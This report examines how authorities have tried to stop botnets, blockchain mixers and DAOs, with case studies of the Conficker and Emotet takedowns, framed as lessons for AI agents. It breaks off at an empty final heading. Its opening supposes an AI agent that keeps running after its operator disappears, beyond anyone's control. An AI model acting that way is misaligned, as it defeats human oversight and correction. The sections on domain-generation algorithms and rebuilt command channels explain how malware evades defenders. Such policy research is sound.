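# What enforcement has worked against ownerless software: botnets, mixers, DAOs and the lessons for AI agents

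## What ownerless software is and what enforcement can act on

Ownerless software is software that keeps running even though no identifiable person both controls it and can be made to stop it. Examples include botnets, which are networks of infected computers, and, more recently, some programs stored on blockchains. An AI agent, which is an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, could become ownerless if it kept running after its operator disappeared.

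Ownerless software is hard to stop because a legal order needs someone to obey it. When a court orders a company to take down an illegal website, the company complies because it has money and staff to lose, which a program does not. De Filippi and Hassan, in *Blockchain Technology as a Regulatory Technology* (2018), say that just as the law cannot prevent a virus from spreading, it cannot shut down autonomous software merely by ordering it to stop. De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers, in *Blockchain Technology and the Rule of Code* (2024), trace the difficulty to who can change the rules. The operator of an ordinary online platform can change what its users may do, so a state can govern the platform by putting pressure on the operator. A public blockchain has no single operator with that power.

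The law can still have some hold over ownerless software, because somebody wrote the program, somebody owns the machines it runs on, and most users reach it through a business with an address. Some scholars describe blockchains as lying outside the legal order, but *Balancing Code and Law* (2026) says this view needs "substantial qualification". How ownerless a program is depends on whether anyone can still change or stop it, and on whether the authorities can find and compel that person.

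### Botnets with and without an operator

The computers in a botnet take instructions from someone other than their owners. The main purpose of Andromeda, a typical botnet, was to install other malware. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre links it to 80 malware families and cites Microsoft's figure that it was detected or blocked on more than a million machines a month.

Infected machines receive instructions over a command channel. In the simplest design, every copy of the malware holds the address of one server and contacts it at intervals. The address may be a number (an IP address) or a domain name, a readable label such as example.org that the internet's naming system translates into a number. A single organisation, called a registry, keeps the master list of names for each ending, such as .org, and companies called registrars sell the names to the public. The malware's operator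 does not keep this list, so if the malware uses a domain name, the registry can redirect the infected machines by changing the entry.

A sinkhole is a server run by defenders that infected machines connect to instead of the criminals' server. To redirect the machines, defenders typically take over domain names, according to *Sinkhole Events & Sinkhole HTTP Reports* (2022) from Shadowserver, a group that passes infection data to network owners. The machines then receive no criminal instructions, and each connection reveals where an infection is, but the machines stay infected. In 2016, police disrupted Avalanche, a criminal platform that carried the command channels of 20 strains of malware, and Shadowserver's sinkholes were still receiving connections from Avalanche malware in 2022.

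A botnet with a hidden operator is ownerless only in a weak sense. Somebody controls it, and arresting that person could end the problem, but the authorities do not know who that person is or cannot make an arrest in the country where they live.

A botnet that its operator has abandoned is further along the scale. One group of attackers turned the PlugX malware into a worm that spread through USB drives, and its copies all contacted a single IP address. In September 2023 researchers at the French security company Sekoia took over that address for $7. Aime and Meslay (2024) report in *Unplugging PlugX* that 90,000 to 100,000 IP addresses a day were still contacting it, and that over six months they counted 2.5 million from more than 170 countries. The daily figure is the better guide to size, since one machine can appear under several addresses. According to the summary of the talk at the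 security conference Botconf, the botnet could be considered "dead", but anyone who held the server could send the infected computers arbitrary commands. Abandonment therefore allowed defenders to take control of the botnet, but a criminal could have bought the address too.

### Programs on a blockchain and the groups that vote on them

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep in identical copies, and to which they add entries without editing old ones. Ethereum is a blockchain that records who holds the currency Ether and stores programs, known as smart contracts, that run when somebody calls them. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), a US appeals court opinion with a useful primer on the technology, gives the example of a vending contract, in which a user sends Ether to a set address and the program assigns that user a digital item. A smart contract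 is mutable if some party can alter it. Developers can make a mutable contract immutable, after which nobody can alter it, remove it, or make it mutable again.

A mixer is a service or program that pools cryptocurrency to hide which deposit matches which withdrawal. In Willett's example, a user pays 100 Ether into a pool, receives a secret password, and later uses it to withdraw 100 Ether to a new address. If nobody else has used the pool, anyone watching can link the deposit to the withdrawal. If five people have each deposited 100 Ether, the match is uncertain, and if thousands have, it is very hard to make.

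An immutable smart contract with known authors presents the opposite problem to a botnet with a hidden operator. The authorities can find the authors, and may arrest them, but the authors can no longer do what an order would require. Tornado Cash, a mixer that the United States sanctioned in 2022, is the best-known program at this far end of the scale. De Filippi and colleagues point out that closing the website people use to reach such a contract does not stop the contract, which becomes accessible again once someone builds another site. They also concede that most people use central websites, whose operators can affect what users are able to do. Enforcement may therefore be able to reach most of a contract's traffic even if it cannot reach the code.

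The last kind is the DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, a group that governs software or funds through votes by holders of a token. A token is a transferable unit recorded on a blockchain, and here it works somewhat like a voting share. For example, Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, lets holders of its token vote on changes to its contracts. With thousands of voters, there seems to be no one to serve with an order.

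Voting records, however, suggest that a few participants control most of the votes in many DAOs. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which as few as three voters, on average, cast the majority of votes on a Compound proposal. Of the 48 DAOs in the paper's own sample, 36 required holders to register before voting, and in 32 of those, holders had registered less than half of the eligible tokens. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an estimate that average turnout is about 6.3%, compared with 70 to 80% in traditional corporations. Many holders also delegate their votes, and *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) cautions that a few delegates may hold most of the delegated power even when a DAO has thousands of them. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*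 (2025) describes a sample of 21 DAOs, in 17 of which fewer than ten token holders, or fewer than ten delegates, held more than half the voting rights.

So a DAO is often closer to the owned end of the scale than its membership suggests, and a regulator may need to find only a handful of people. But the blockchain identifies voters by the address of a wallet, the account that holds their tokens, and investigators may not be able to match that address to a person. Even if they can, no vote can change a contract that is already immutable.

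### The five levers

When nobody can obey an order, enforcement has to act on what the software depends on. It can act on five such dependencies.

| Lever | What pulling it means | Who can pull it |
|---|---|---|
| Running copies | Deleting or disabling the program on the machines that run it | Police, usually with a court's permission; national cybersecurity agencies; the machines' owners |
| Command channel | Cutting or taking over the route by which instructions arrive | Police, internet providers, security companies, volunteer researchers |
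| Names and hosting | Withdrawing or redirecting domain names and rented servers | Courts, by order; registries, registrars and web hosts, under an order or their own terms |
| Money and access services | Freezing funds, or closing the businesses and websites through which people reach the software | Sanctions authorities and regulators; exchanges, stablecoin issuers and website operators |
| People | Arresting, prosecuting, suing or sanctioning operators, developers or users | Police, prosecutors, regulators, courts |

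One action can pull two levers. Redirecting a domain name, for instance, acts on names and often takes over the command channel as well.

Removing running copies is the most direct method and legally the most delicate, because the machines belong to victims. *Western Law Enforcement Agencies are Going on the Cyber Offensive*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes police forces removing malware from people's devices, often without the users' foreknowledge. The FBI did this to PlugX in January 2025, according to Schneier (2025) in *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers*. Sekoia held the server and could have sent a removal command, but it left the decision to national authorities. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, an agency lists the networks in its country that are open to disinfection, and for three months any infected machine that contacts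 the server from those networks receives a removal command or program. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for the sinkhole's records and 22 showed interest in going further. It remains unsettled whether private firms should have authority to act on their own, and RUSI's *Deputising UK Counter-Cybercrime Operations* examines this question for Britain.

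Volunteers and companies have more freedom with command channels and domain names. In *Sinkholes and Internet Hygiene*, the volunteer project abuse.ch reported sinkholing more than 50,000 domain names in six years. Registries and registrars usually act on a court order. *Guidance for Preparing Domain Name Orders, Seizures & Takedowns* (2012), from ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, explains what information an order must contain before they can carry it out. Since April 2024, their contracts with ICANN have also required them to mitigate abuse, as ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations in the Registrar Accreditation Agreement* sets out.

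Blocking funds works best against custodial services, in which an operator holds the users' money. An exchange that holds its customers' keys can refuse a transaction or freeze a balance when police ask. The US Treasury can go further by designating a person, entity or property, which puts it on the sanctions list and bars US persons from dealing with it. Non-custodial software leaves users in sole control of their funds, so those funds can be frozen only when they pass through an exchange or some other access service.

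What pressure on people can achieve depends on what those people can still do. De Filippi and colleagues note that developers of a public blockchain can propose a change but cannot impose it, because everyone who runs a copy chooses whether to install it. English judges have disagreed about what this means for developers' legal duties. In a case over allegedly stolen bitcoin, the High Court held that the developers had no duty to help the owner recover the coins. The Court of Appeal thought a duty was arguable, since only the developers could patch the software, and sent the case to trial. The claimant dropped the case in April 2024, so no court settled the point. Users are the last resort, but a rule that penalises holding certain tokens can catch people who never asked for them, because anyone can send tokens to a stranger's wallet.

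### Five tests of a takedown

Announcements of takedowns tend to report what happened on the day. Judging whether one worked takes five questions:

1. What stopped?
2. For how long?
3. What kept running?
4. What did the action cost bystanders?
5. Did it hold up in court?

Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, use a similar scheme for attacks that lock a victim's files for ransom. They grade an intervention by its severity, scope, longevity and reversibility, and value as a signal, and they warn against equating publicity with impact. Signalling matters less when no operator is left to deter, but bystanders and courts matter more because enforcement then falls on registries, exchanges and users who may have done nothing wrong. ICANN's *The Value of Assessing Collateral Damage Before Requesting a Domain Seizure* reports that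 seizures have had severe unintended consequences for legitimate websites and other investigators.

An invented case shows how the first two answers can differ. Suppose malware has infected 40,000 home security cameras, which take instructions from a server at one domain name. The operator rents them out to flood websites with traffic. On Monday police take a court order to the registry, which points the name at a sinkhole. By evening all 40,000 cameras are connecting to the sinkhole and the attacks have stopped. But nobody has identified the operator, and shops still sell cameras with the same flaw, so the operator registers a new name and infects more cameras. Five weeks later the attacks are back at their old level. The takedown stopped the whole botnet, but it did not help anyone attacked in week six.

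Something close to this happened in December 2018, when the FBI seized the domain names of 15 websites selling such attacks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that one of the services moved to a domain name that had been registered that June and left unused until the seizure. Within three days, the new site was among the million most visited in the world. Machines can also stay infected for years after a takedown. The US authorities and their partners sinkholed VPNFilter, a botnet of routers and other network devices, in May 2018. Two years later, many routers were still compromised, according to research cited in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025). In February 2022, British and American agencies disclosed Cyclops Blink, which they regarded as a more advanced replacement for VPNFilter, according to Shadowserver's *News & Insights*.

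The wider evidence on how long disruption lasts is mixed. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) cites research in which most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, although the effects appeared to last longer when the takedown included a seizure. In *What To Do Against Ransomware*, Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues (2024) report more encouraging results. They followed 17 ransomware groups that were publishing victims' names when the authorities acted against them. Eight carried on, typically with fewer victims than before, seven ceased operating and two reappeared under new names. Groups most often ceased after losing the server on which they published the names, although nine of the 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts interviewed had expected this measure to be merely symbolic. Seventeen groups are too few to draw firm conclusions from, and all of them had operators who could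 be scared into stopping.

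## Conficker: blocking the domain names infected machines would call

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone opening a file. From November 2008 it infected millions of Windows machines and joined them into a botnet whose operator nobody could identify. Because there was no one to arrest, volunteers, companies and domain registries tried to take every domain name the infected machines would contact before the worm's author could register it. The author stopped using the botnet after about six months, but nearly a million machines were still infected six years later.

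Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw on 23 October 2008, four weeks before the worm appeared. The company released it outside its monthly schedule because attackers already had working code. Chinese hackers were reportedly selling, for $37.80, a kit that exploited the flaw, according to *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* by Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran of the research institute SRI International.

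The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a lessons-learned report for the US Department of Homeland Security, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. For most of 20 November 2008, about 3,000 infected computers an hour probed SRI's monitoring network, only slightly more than usual. By nine the next morning, the figure was 115,000 an hour. A second version, released in late December, also spread through USB drives and weak passwords.

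### How the machines computed the names

Earlier botnets typically relied on a few dozen fixed domain names, and defenders had learned to block them. Conficker used a domain-generation algorithm, a procedure that computes a fresh list of names every day. SRI's researchers took the first version apart and found that it worked like this:

1. The infected machine obtains the date from a popular website, such as Google or Yahoo.
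2. It converts the date into a number called a seed and feeds this to a pseudo-random number generator. The generator's output looks random, but the same seed always produces the same output.
3. The generator picks a length of 5 to 11 letters, then each letter, then an ending such as .com or .org. The machine repeats this until it has 250 names.
4. The machine looks up the names on the list. Most do not exist, but if one leads to a server, the machine asks that server for a file.
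5. The machine checks the file's digital signature and runs the file only if the signature matches the author's key.

On any given day, every infected machine therefore has the same list. Conficker's author can run the same procedure, register one of the 250 names, and wait for all the machines to contact it. Defenders who seize that name gain little, because the machines will have a new list the next day.

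A weakness of the scheme is that every copy of the worm contains the algorithm, so researchers who reverse-engineer a copy can enter any future date and get that day's names. Porras and colleagues computed the lists for several months ahead, registered some of the names, and counted the machines that contacted them. By early February 2009, they estimated that the active botnet included about one million machines with version A and under three million with version B.

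Conficker rejected any file that its author had not signed, so defenders who controlled one of its domain names, unlike those who controlled the PlugX server, could not give the infected machines orders.

The contest was also lopsided, since the defenders had to hold all 250 names every day and the author needed only one.

### A volunteer group and the registries

The security company FireEye had tried the same method in late 2008 against Srizbi, a spam botnet. For about two weeks, FireEye registered the domain names before the criminals could. Then it could not afford to continue, and the criminals regained control of the botnet.

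In January 2009 a small firm called Support Intelligence was registering 500 domain names a day, as many as Conficker versions A and B together generated daily. It had been paying for them itself. Other companies contributed, but *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello 2010), ICANN's account of the episode, calls this approach "fundamentally unsustainable".

The registries could withhold a whole batch of names from sale, so nobody had to buy them. On 3 February, ICANN, the FBI, Microsoft and several security researchers met in Atlanta with the three companies that ran .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz. The three companies volunteered to block the names. ICANN agreed to waive its registration fees, which it said nobody had asked it to do before, and to handle the contract exceptions the blocking required. Version B also used .cn, and the Chinese authorities agreed to cooperate sooner than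 the group had expected.

The alliance, which became known as the Conficker Working Group, announced itself on 12 February. By then it had registered every domain name that infected machines would call over the next ten days. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of Conficker's author.

### From 250 names a day to 50,000

Conficker's author seems to have been watching the blocking effort. Within days, a revised version B appeared that could receive updates without calling a domain name. In early March, infected machines began to receive version C, which would start generating 50,000 names a day on 1 April. *Conficker C Analysis* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) suggests that this change may have been "a direct retort" to the blocking.

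| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seen | November 2008 | December 2008 | March 2009 |
| Names generated each day | 250 | 250 | 50,000, from 1 April |
| Top-level domains (endings such as .com) | 5 | 8 | 110 |
| Names each machine tried | All 250, every 3 hours | All 250, every 2 hours | 500, once a day |
| Machines that one missed name would reach in a day | Nearly all those online | Nearly all those online | About 1% |

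The last row follows from how many names the worm generated each day and how many of them each machine tried. A version C machine picked 500 names at random from the day's 50,000, so if the defenders missed one name and the author registered it, about 1% of those machines would call it that day. With versions A and B, almost every machine that was switched on would have called it within two or three hours.

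Failing to block a single domain name therefore did much less harm, but such failures had become much more likely. Symantec's *W32.Downadup.C Pseudo-Random Domain Name Generation* (2009) also calculates that one name would reach 1% of infected machines in a day, and estimates that an author who registered one name a day could reach a third of them within a month. If each day's picks are independent, the share is a little lower, at 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Reaching even 1% might have been enough, because version C machines could also pass files to one another over a peer-to-peer channel that needed no domain names.

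The working group had less than three weeks to get 50,000 names a day blocked across more than 100 countries. Most of the new suffixes were national, such as .uk or .fr, and the registries that run them are subject to their own countries' laws. ICANN had never tried to coordinate an emergency response with all of them, and it did not always have the right contact details. The version C list used 116 suffixes, with an average of about 430 names a day for each, so every registry that declined would leave hundreds of names unblocked each day.

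The response that followed was mostly voluntary. Some national registries said they needed a court order to block a name that somebody already owned, and a few said that registering the names would break domestic rules. One accused ICANN of threatening it. The vast majority cooperated anyway. Piscitello points out that when the list of names changes daily, waiting even one day for a court order can hamper the response. Compelling registries in more than 100 countries through the courts would probably have taken too long.

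The US government contributed little as an institution, although it funded SRI's research and individual officials were in touch with the volunteers. One volunteer described the government's role as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge".

### Costs to website owners and volunteers

The domain names Conficker generated at random sometimes belonged to real websites. One that infected machines were due to contact on 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, and traffic from millions of machines could have slowed the site or knocked it offline. The airline redirected the name to one of the group's sinkholes after a security company published a warning.

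The volunteers checked such collisions one by one. If they could not confirm that a site was legitimate, the registrar or registry took it down. A few owners complained, and the volunteer group promptly restored their sites. According to some analysts, the Chinese authorities took over names that already had owners without checking them first. The Rendon Group considers the error rate surprisingly low, but acknowledges that some might question the volunteer group's authority to take down names without regulatory oversight. The volunteer group settled the complaints informally, so they offer little evidence of how the blocking would have fared in court.

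The effort also took up much of its members' time. Many had other full-time jobs and did the work at night and at weekends. One member thought that Zeus, another family of malware, had grown so large partly because "we were all working on Conficker".

### Whether the author lost control

In March the group failed to register some of the domain names. The Rendon Group's chronology describes two, due on 10 and 17 March, but a later passage in the same report gives the number as three. Nearly a million machines moved from versions A and B to version C despite the blocking, which may have been a quarter of the botnet or more, based on SRI's February estimate of under four million active machines. One member of the group wrote on 19 March, "We've lost the battle from a/b to c," but later analysis suggested this was too gloomy, since most machines had stayed on the older versions.

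On 1 April, amid heavy press coverage, nothing happened. The group had blocked the names, and the botnet did not update.

About a week later the author reached the version C machines through the peer-to-peer channel instead. The update installed a spam program and scareware, which frightens people into buying fake antivirus software. The update was set to remove itself on 3 May, which led some researchers to suspect that the author had rented the machines to another criminal group. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought the fake software, at $50 to $100 each. No one has seen the author use the botnet since.

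The working group says its biggest success was keeping the author from controlling the botnet. Fourteen of the 15 members interviewed for the lessons-learned report called the effort at least a qualified success at slowing the malware and preventing a major attack. But they were judging their own work, and the scareware episode shows that the author could still command part of the botnet. The claim that the group kept the author from control is much stronger for versions A and B, which had no comparable peer-to-peer channel and made up most of the infected machines.

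It is also unclear how much the blocking contributed to the author's restraint. Several working group members believed that a determined author would have found and exploited an error in their lists. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) summarises a different explanation from the journalist Mark Bowden, who argued that the botnet had grown far beyond what its makers wanted and had become "too hot to use". Both explanations could be true, since the working group helped make the botnet conspicuous. But such publicity deters only an author who is worried about being caught.

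Keeping the names blocked took daily work for as long as infected machines remained. The group had blocked several million names by the time of the lessons-learned report, and nearly all the national registries had agreed to continue until the end of 2009. Some of them then said they would stop blocking version C's names, citing the unpaid work and doubts about their legal position. Piscitello concludes that blocking lists of names at registries does not scale, because malware authors can add names and endings more easily than defenders can recruit registries.

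ICANN afterwards created a procedure that lets registries of generic endings, such as .com, quickly get contract terms waived in an emergency. But ICANN's *Issue Report DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025) says that police must still contact each registry individually about domain names generated by malware, and that no central clearinghouse distributes lists of them. The GNSO, which makes ICANN's policy for generic endings, had suggested this coordination problem as one of three priorities for new rules. ICANN staff recommended starting with the other two because they thought coordination could be handled outside the registries' contracts.

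In June 2026, *DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2026), by the committee that represents governments at ICANN (the GAC), still listed central coordination as a gap, and webhosting.today's *ICANN meets June 8* (2026) described a separate, faster-moving effort to deal with generated domain names.

### The machines nobody cleaned

The group's members regarded their failure to clean up infected computers as their biggest. One called the cleanup an "absolute failure", and another thought it was impossible from the start. Microsoft had released a removal tool in January 2009, but it did not reach people who never updated their computers, and the worm disabled automatic updates. Version C also blocked access to the websites of Microsoft and the main antivirus companies.

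The working group could not use the sinkholes to remove Conficker, because infected machines would have rejected an unsigned removal program. Rodney Joffe of the registry company Neustar, who later led the group, complained that laws against running programs on other people's computers also stopped researchers from releasing a cure. Police later removed the Emotet malware remotely, but for Conficker the group had to rely on the machines' owners and their internet providers.

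Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology examined how well that worked. Conficker suited the study because its author had abandoned it, so changes in the number of infections mostly reflected cleanup rather than new attacks. The researchers compared 62 countries using the sinkhole's records from February 2009 to September 2014.

Counting infected machines from these records is difficult because IP addresses change more often in some countries than in others. A German household's address typically changed every 24 hours, while a Dutch one could stay the same for months. Over a week, one infected computer in Germany could be counted as seven. To limit this distortion, the researchers divided the average number of addresses seen per hour by each country's number of broadband subscribers.

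They then fitted a curve to each country's figures. Infections grew towards a ceiling, peaked, and fell by a roughly constant percentage each week. After the peak, the number of infected machines at time *t* was

*H* × e^(−γ(*t* − *t*ₚ))

where *H* is the number at the peak, *t*ₚ is the week of the peak, and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009. Over 52 weeks this gives 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52), a fall of about 37% a year, so the typical country needed about a year and a half to halve its infections. The slowest countries managed about 23% a year and the fastest over 50%.

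Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national anti-botnet centres to speed up cleanup. The centres typically collected data on infections, told internet providers which customers to warn, and offered help with removal. Germany's also ran a call centre. The researchers expected infections in these countries to grow more slowly, peak lower and be cleaned up faster, but found no clear evidence of any of these.

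A test comparing rates of decline in countries with and without centres gave a p-value of 0.54, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time. Few countries had centres, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Staff at the German centre also said much of the country's response to Conficker took place before the centre opened in 2010. But the result does not support the hope that notifying people through a national scheme would clear the botnet quickly.

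One possible reason is that internet providers decided contacting customers was not worth the cost, because the sinkhole had left the botnet without an operator. Participants in the German and Dutch schemes said they had passed the Conficker data to providers. Two North American providers that did contact their customers told the researchers that some ignored repeated warnings and others were soon reinfected.

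Ignoring these machines was risky, because a computer that is open to Conficker is often open to other malware. The researchers compared their records with sinkhole data for GameoverZeus, a more recent and more serious threat. About 15% of the IP addresses infected with GameoverZeus also appeared in the Conficker records over six weeks in late 2014. Changing and shared addresses may inflate that figure, but a day-by-day comparison still gave 6%.

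The study explained differences in countries' peak infection levels much better than differences in how quickly they cleaned up. Software piracy rates and general digital development accounted for 78% of the variation in peak infections per user of Windows XP or Vista, the main vulnerable systems. Countries with high piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as high as those with low piracy, other things being equal. Users of pirated Windows often turned off automatic updates for fear that an update would disable their copy. Countries with low digital development had peaks about 2.2 times as high as those with high development.

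The researchers tested whether the speed of cleanup simply reflected how quickly people replaced old computers, and found a weak correlation of 0.26. In many countries, infections fell more slowly than the share of people using Windows XP and Vista, which suggests that owners of infected machines were less likely than average to upgrade. The researchers concluded that governments should support security updates that install by default, including on unlicensed copies of Windows, and keep sinkholes funded for the long term.

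### Later counts and the search for the author

By April 2010, Mikko Hypponen of the security company F-Secure was calling Conficker a "headless botnet" (Prince, *Conficker*, 2010). An October 2009 estimate had put its size at about seven million machines. Seven years after the outbreak, the working group was still counting more than 600,000 infected addresses (Graham Cluley, *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating*). Bekker reports up to 500,000 infected machines in 2019.

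The security company Trend Micro reported a much higher number, 2,564,618 infections in 2017 (CyberScoop, 2017). That yearly total may include machines infected more than once, so it isn't evidence that the botnet had grown again.

Microsoft's reward did not lead to the author being publicly identified. Version A did not infect computers with Ukrainian keyboards, so researchers suspected someone in Ukraine who wanted to avoid the local police. By 2019, according to Bowden, most experts blamed Ukrainian cybercriminals. In an earlier PBS interview, *Book Chronicles Fight to Save Web From Sophisticated Computer Worm*, Bowden said that the FBI might know who was responsible but had been unable to arrest them.

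In 2011 the FBI and police in several other countries arrested people associated with the scareware ring, which had taken $72 million. Bekker mentions charges against several Ukrainians and a Swede, but does not say any of them was charged with writing the worm. The arrests came in mid-2011, when the number of infected machines was already falling, so they do not explain the decline.

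## Emotet: seizing the servers and uninstalling the malware remotely

Emotet was a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. Police took over its servers in January 2021, and in April a program they had written deleted the malware from victims' machines. The people fighting Conficker had to leave that step to the machines' owners. But police had not caught everyone who ran Emotet, and the botnet was running again by November.

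### A business that sold access

Emotet began in 2014 as a banking trojan, a program that steals online banking details. It spread through emails with Word documents that looked like invoices, shipping notices or information about COVID-19. If the recipient opened the document and enabled macros (small programs inside a document), a macro installed Emotet.

The operators later earned money by installing other criminals' malware on the machines they controlled. *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), from Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, names the TrickBot botnet and the Ryuk ransomware among those that benefited. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that a 2017 infection disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and caused more than $1.4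 million in losses.

Several hundred servers supported this business. Some managed infected machines, some spread the malware to new ones and others served the paying customers. Many of the servers that spread the malware were ordinary websites that the operators had hacked without the owners' knowledge. Infected machines contacted relays, which passed their traffic to a smaller number of servers further back. The operators could easily replace a lost relay, so police needed to reach the servers at the back and take over the whole network at once.

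### The takeover in January 2021

The operation followed a two-year investigation, according to DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021). Authorities from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took part. *Operation Reacharound* (Paganini, 2021) reports that they gained control of at least 700 servers.

Some accounts mention two arrests in Ukraine. *Europol* (2021), from the investigative journalism network OCCRP, says only that Ukrainian police had identified two citizens who took part in the scheme, and that a police video showed officers raiding a home.

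Investigators found that the servers held the IP addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and mid-January 2021, including more than 45,000 in the United States. The FBI told over 20 American hosting companies that the criminals had compromised addresses on their networks, and it alerted authorities in more than 50 countries to hundreds more compromised addresses.

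The police then used Emotet's update system against it:

1. Police in the countries where the servers stood replaced the Emotet file on them with a file of their own.
2. Infected computers downloaded the police file at their next scheduled update.
3. The police file contacted only a police server. The operators lost control of the machines, and investigators could record which ones were infected.
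4. At 1 p.m. on 25 April 2021, by each computer's own clock, the file deleted the entries that made Windows start Emotet, and then it stopped running.

Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA, led the removal. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that the BKA, when asked about the three-month delay, pointed to an earlier statement. It had said it needed to identify the infected systems to seize evidence and to let their users clean them completely. A complete cleanup mattered because the police file removed only Emotet and left any ransomware or password stealer that the botnet's customers had already installed.

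By mid-April the BKA had redirected more than 50,000 systems to its own server. That is far fewer than 1.6 million, probably because the larger number includes every machine infected over more than nine months, even those their owners had since cleaned.

### The legal power to send commands to strangers' computers

American courts first allowed something similar in 2011, against a botnet called Coreflood that stole passwords and banking details. The Justice Department seized five servers and 29 domain names and sued 13 unnamed defendants in a federal court in Connecticut. The court issued a temporary restraining order that let the government run a replacement server. When an infected computer in the United States contacted the replacement, the server sent back a command that made the malware stop running.

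The command left Coreflood installed, so the malware started again whenever the computer restarted, and the server had to repeat the command. Even so, contacts from American machines fell from nearly 800,000 a day to under 100,000 in about ten days, according to the government's court filings. To delete the malware, the FBI asked owners for written consent, and by June it had sent about 19,000 removal commands on behalf of roughly two dozen victims, mostly organisations. The defendants never appeared, so nobody contested the order.

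Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants, generally lets a judge authorise searches only within the judge's own district. This was an obstacle to criminal investigations of botnets, because a large botnet may have victims in all 94 federal districts. Since 1 December 2016, a single judge has been able to authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more districts. Officers must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, and can do so electronically.

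The amended rule mentions searching computers and seizing or copying information, but not deleting malware. Prosecutors have still obtained warrants under it to remove malware. In April 2021, the same month as the Emotet removal, the FBI deleted hundreds of web shells (programs that give an intruder control of a server) from Microsoft Exchange email servers without the owners' consent.

The FBI went further in August 2023 with Qakbot, another botnet that installed malware for ransomware groups. It gained access to Qakbot's servers and found more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. It then redirected the computers to its own servers, which sent them a command to download a program that would uninstall the malware. The Justice Department also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency but announced no arrests. Microsoft saw new emails spreading Qakbot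 that December.

In the Emotet case, American officials had been more cautious. The FBI stressed in its affidavit that foreign police, not FBI agents, had replaced the file on servers outside the United States. The security company Malwarebytes pointed to this passage when it called sending code through a botnet, even with good intentions, a "thorny topic".

The BKA based its part of the operation on criminal procedure, describing the redirection of infected machines as a way to seize evidence. This justifies recording the machines' addresses better than deleting a program from them, since deletion secures no evidence. A bill published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, is meant to give the BKA and the Federal Police clear powers to avert cyberattacks, which suggests that its drafters found the existing powers unclear.

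### Consent, damage and borders

The main objection to remote removal is that the owners never agreed to it. Supporters can answer that the owners hadn't agreed to Emotet either, and that their computers were already running whatever criminals sent. Asking each owner first would also have left many machines infected, as the attempts to warn Conficker's victims showed. But police who can install a removal program can also install other software, so the limits a court sets are very important. The Justice Department said the Emotet operation touched only information the botnet's operators had installed, and no information belonging to the computers' owners.

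A removal program could also damage a computer, and police cannot test it on every machine it will reach. A failure would matter most on a computer that runs something critical, such as hospital equipment. In the Coreflood case, the FBI said it knew of no harm from its removal commands. Malwarebytes described the Emotet routine as "very simple", although the program failed to move its own file to a temporary folder as intended. The lack of complaints is only weak evidence that nothing went wrong, because owners who did not know about the program would have had little reason to blame it for a fault.

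Borders are a harder problem. Eight countries took part in the Emotet operation, but the police file ran on infected computers worldwide, including in countries that had no part in the decision. Rule 41 does not solve this, since an American judge cannot consent on behalf of another state. The later PlugX campaign let each country decide, which respects national authority but leaves machines infected wherever a government declines or does not answer.

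Judges approved the American operations after hearing only from the government. The victims were not parties and the criminals did not appear in court, so the operations provide little evidence of whether remote removal would survive a legal challenge.

### How Emotet came back

On the evening of 14 November 2021, almost ten months after the takeover, researchers at the German security company G Data noticed that computers infected with TrickBot were downloading a file that turned out to be Emotet. Emotet had previously installed TrickBot for a fee. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) quotes Cryptolaemus, a group of volunteer researchers who had helped the police, as saying they had known Emotet could return this way.

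TrickBot had survived a takedown attempt led by Microsoft in October 2020. The police file had left other malware in place, so some of the computers used to rebuild Emotet may originally have been infected with TrickBot through Emotet.

The gang had also set up new command servers. At first the botnet was small and sent no spam. By March 2022 the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines since the botnet's return, compared with 1.6 million that police had found over a period about twice as long.

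The raid in Ukraine had evidently missed people with access to Emotet's code and the contacts to distribute it. In 2024 police were still looking for the person they considered its mastermind, and published a video asking for information about someone who used the name "Odd".

Emotet was active in bursts for another year and a half. It stopped sending spam between July and November 2022, resumed for a few days, and paused again until March 2023. Researchers recorded its last large campaigns that spring. A likely cause of the decline is that Microsoft began blocking macros in files from the internet by default in 2022, because Emotet had relied on those macros to infect computers. No arrest or server seizure explains the decline. The gang tried other types of attachment, including files for Microsoft's note-taking program OneNote, but did not regain its earlier reach.

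### From single strikes to Operation Endgame

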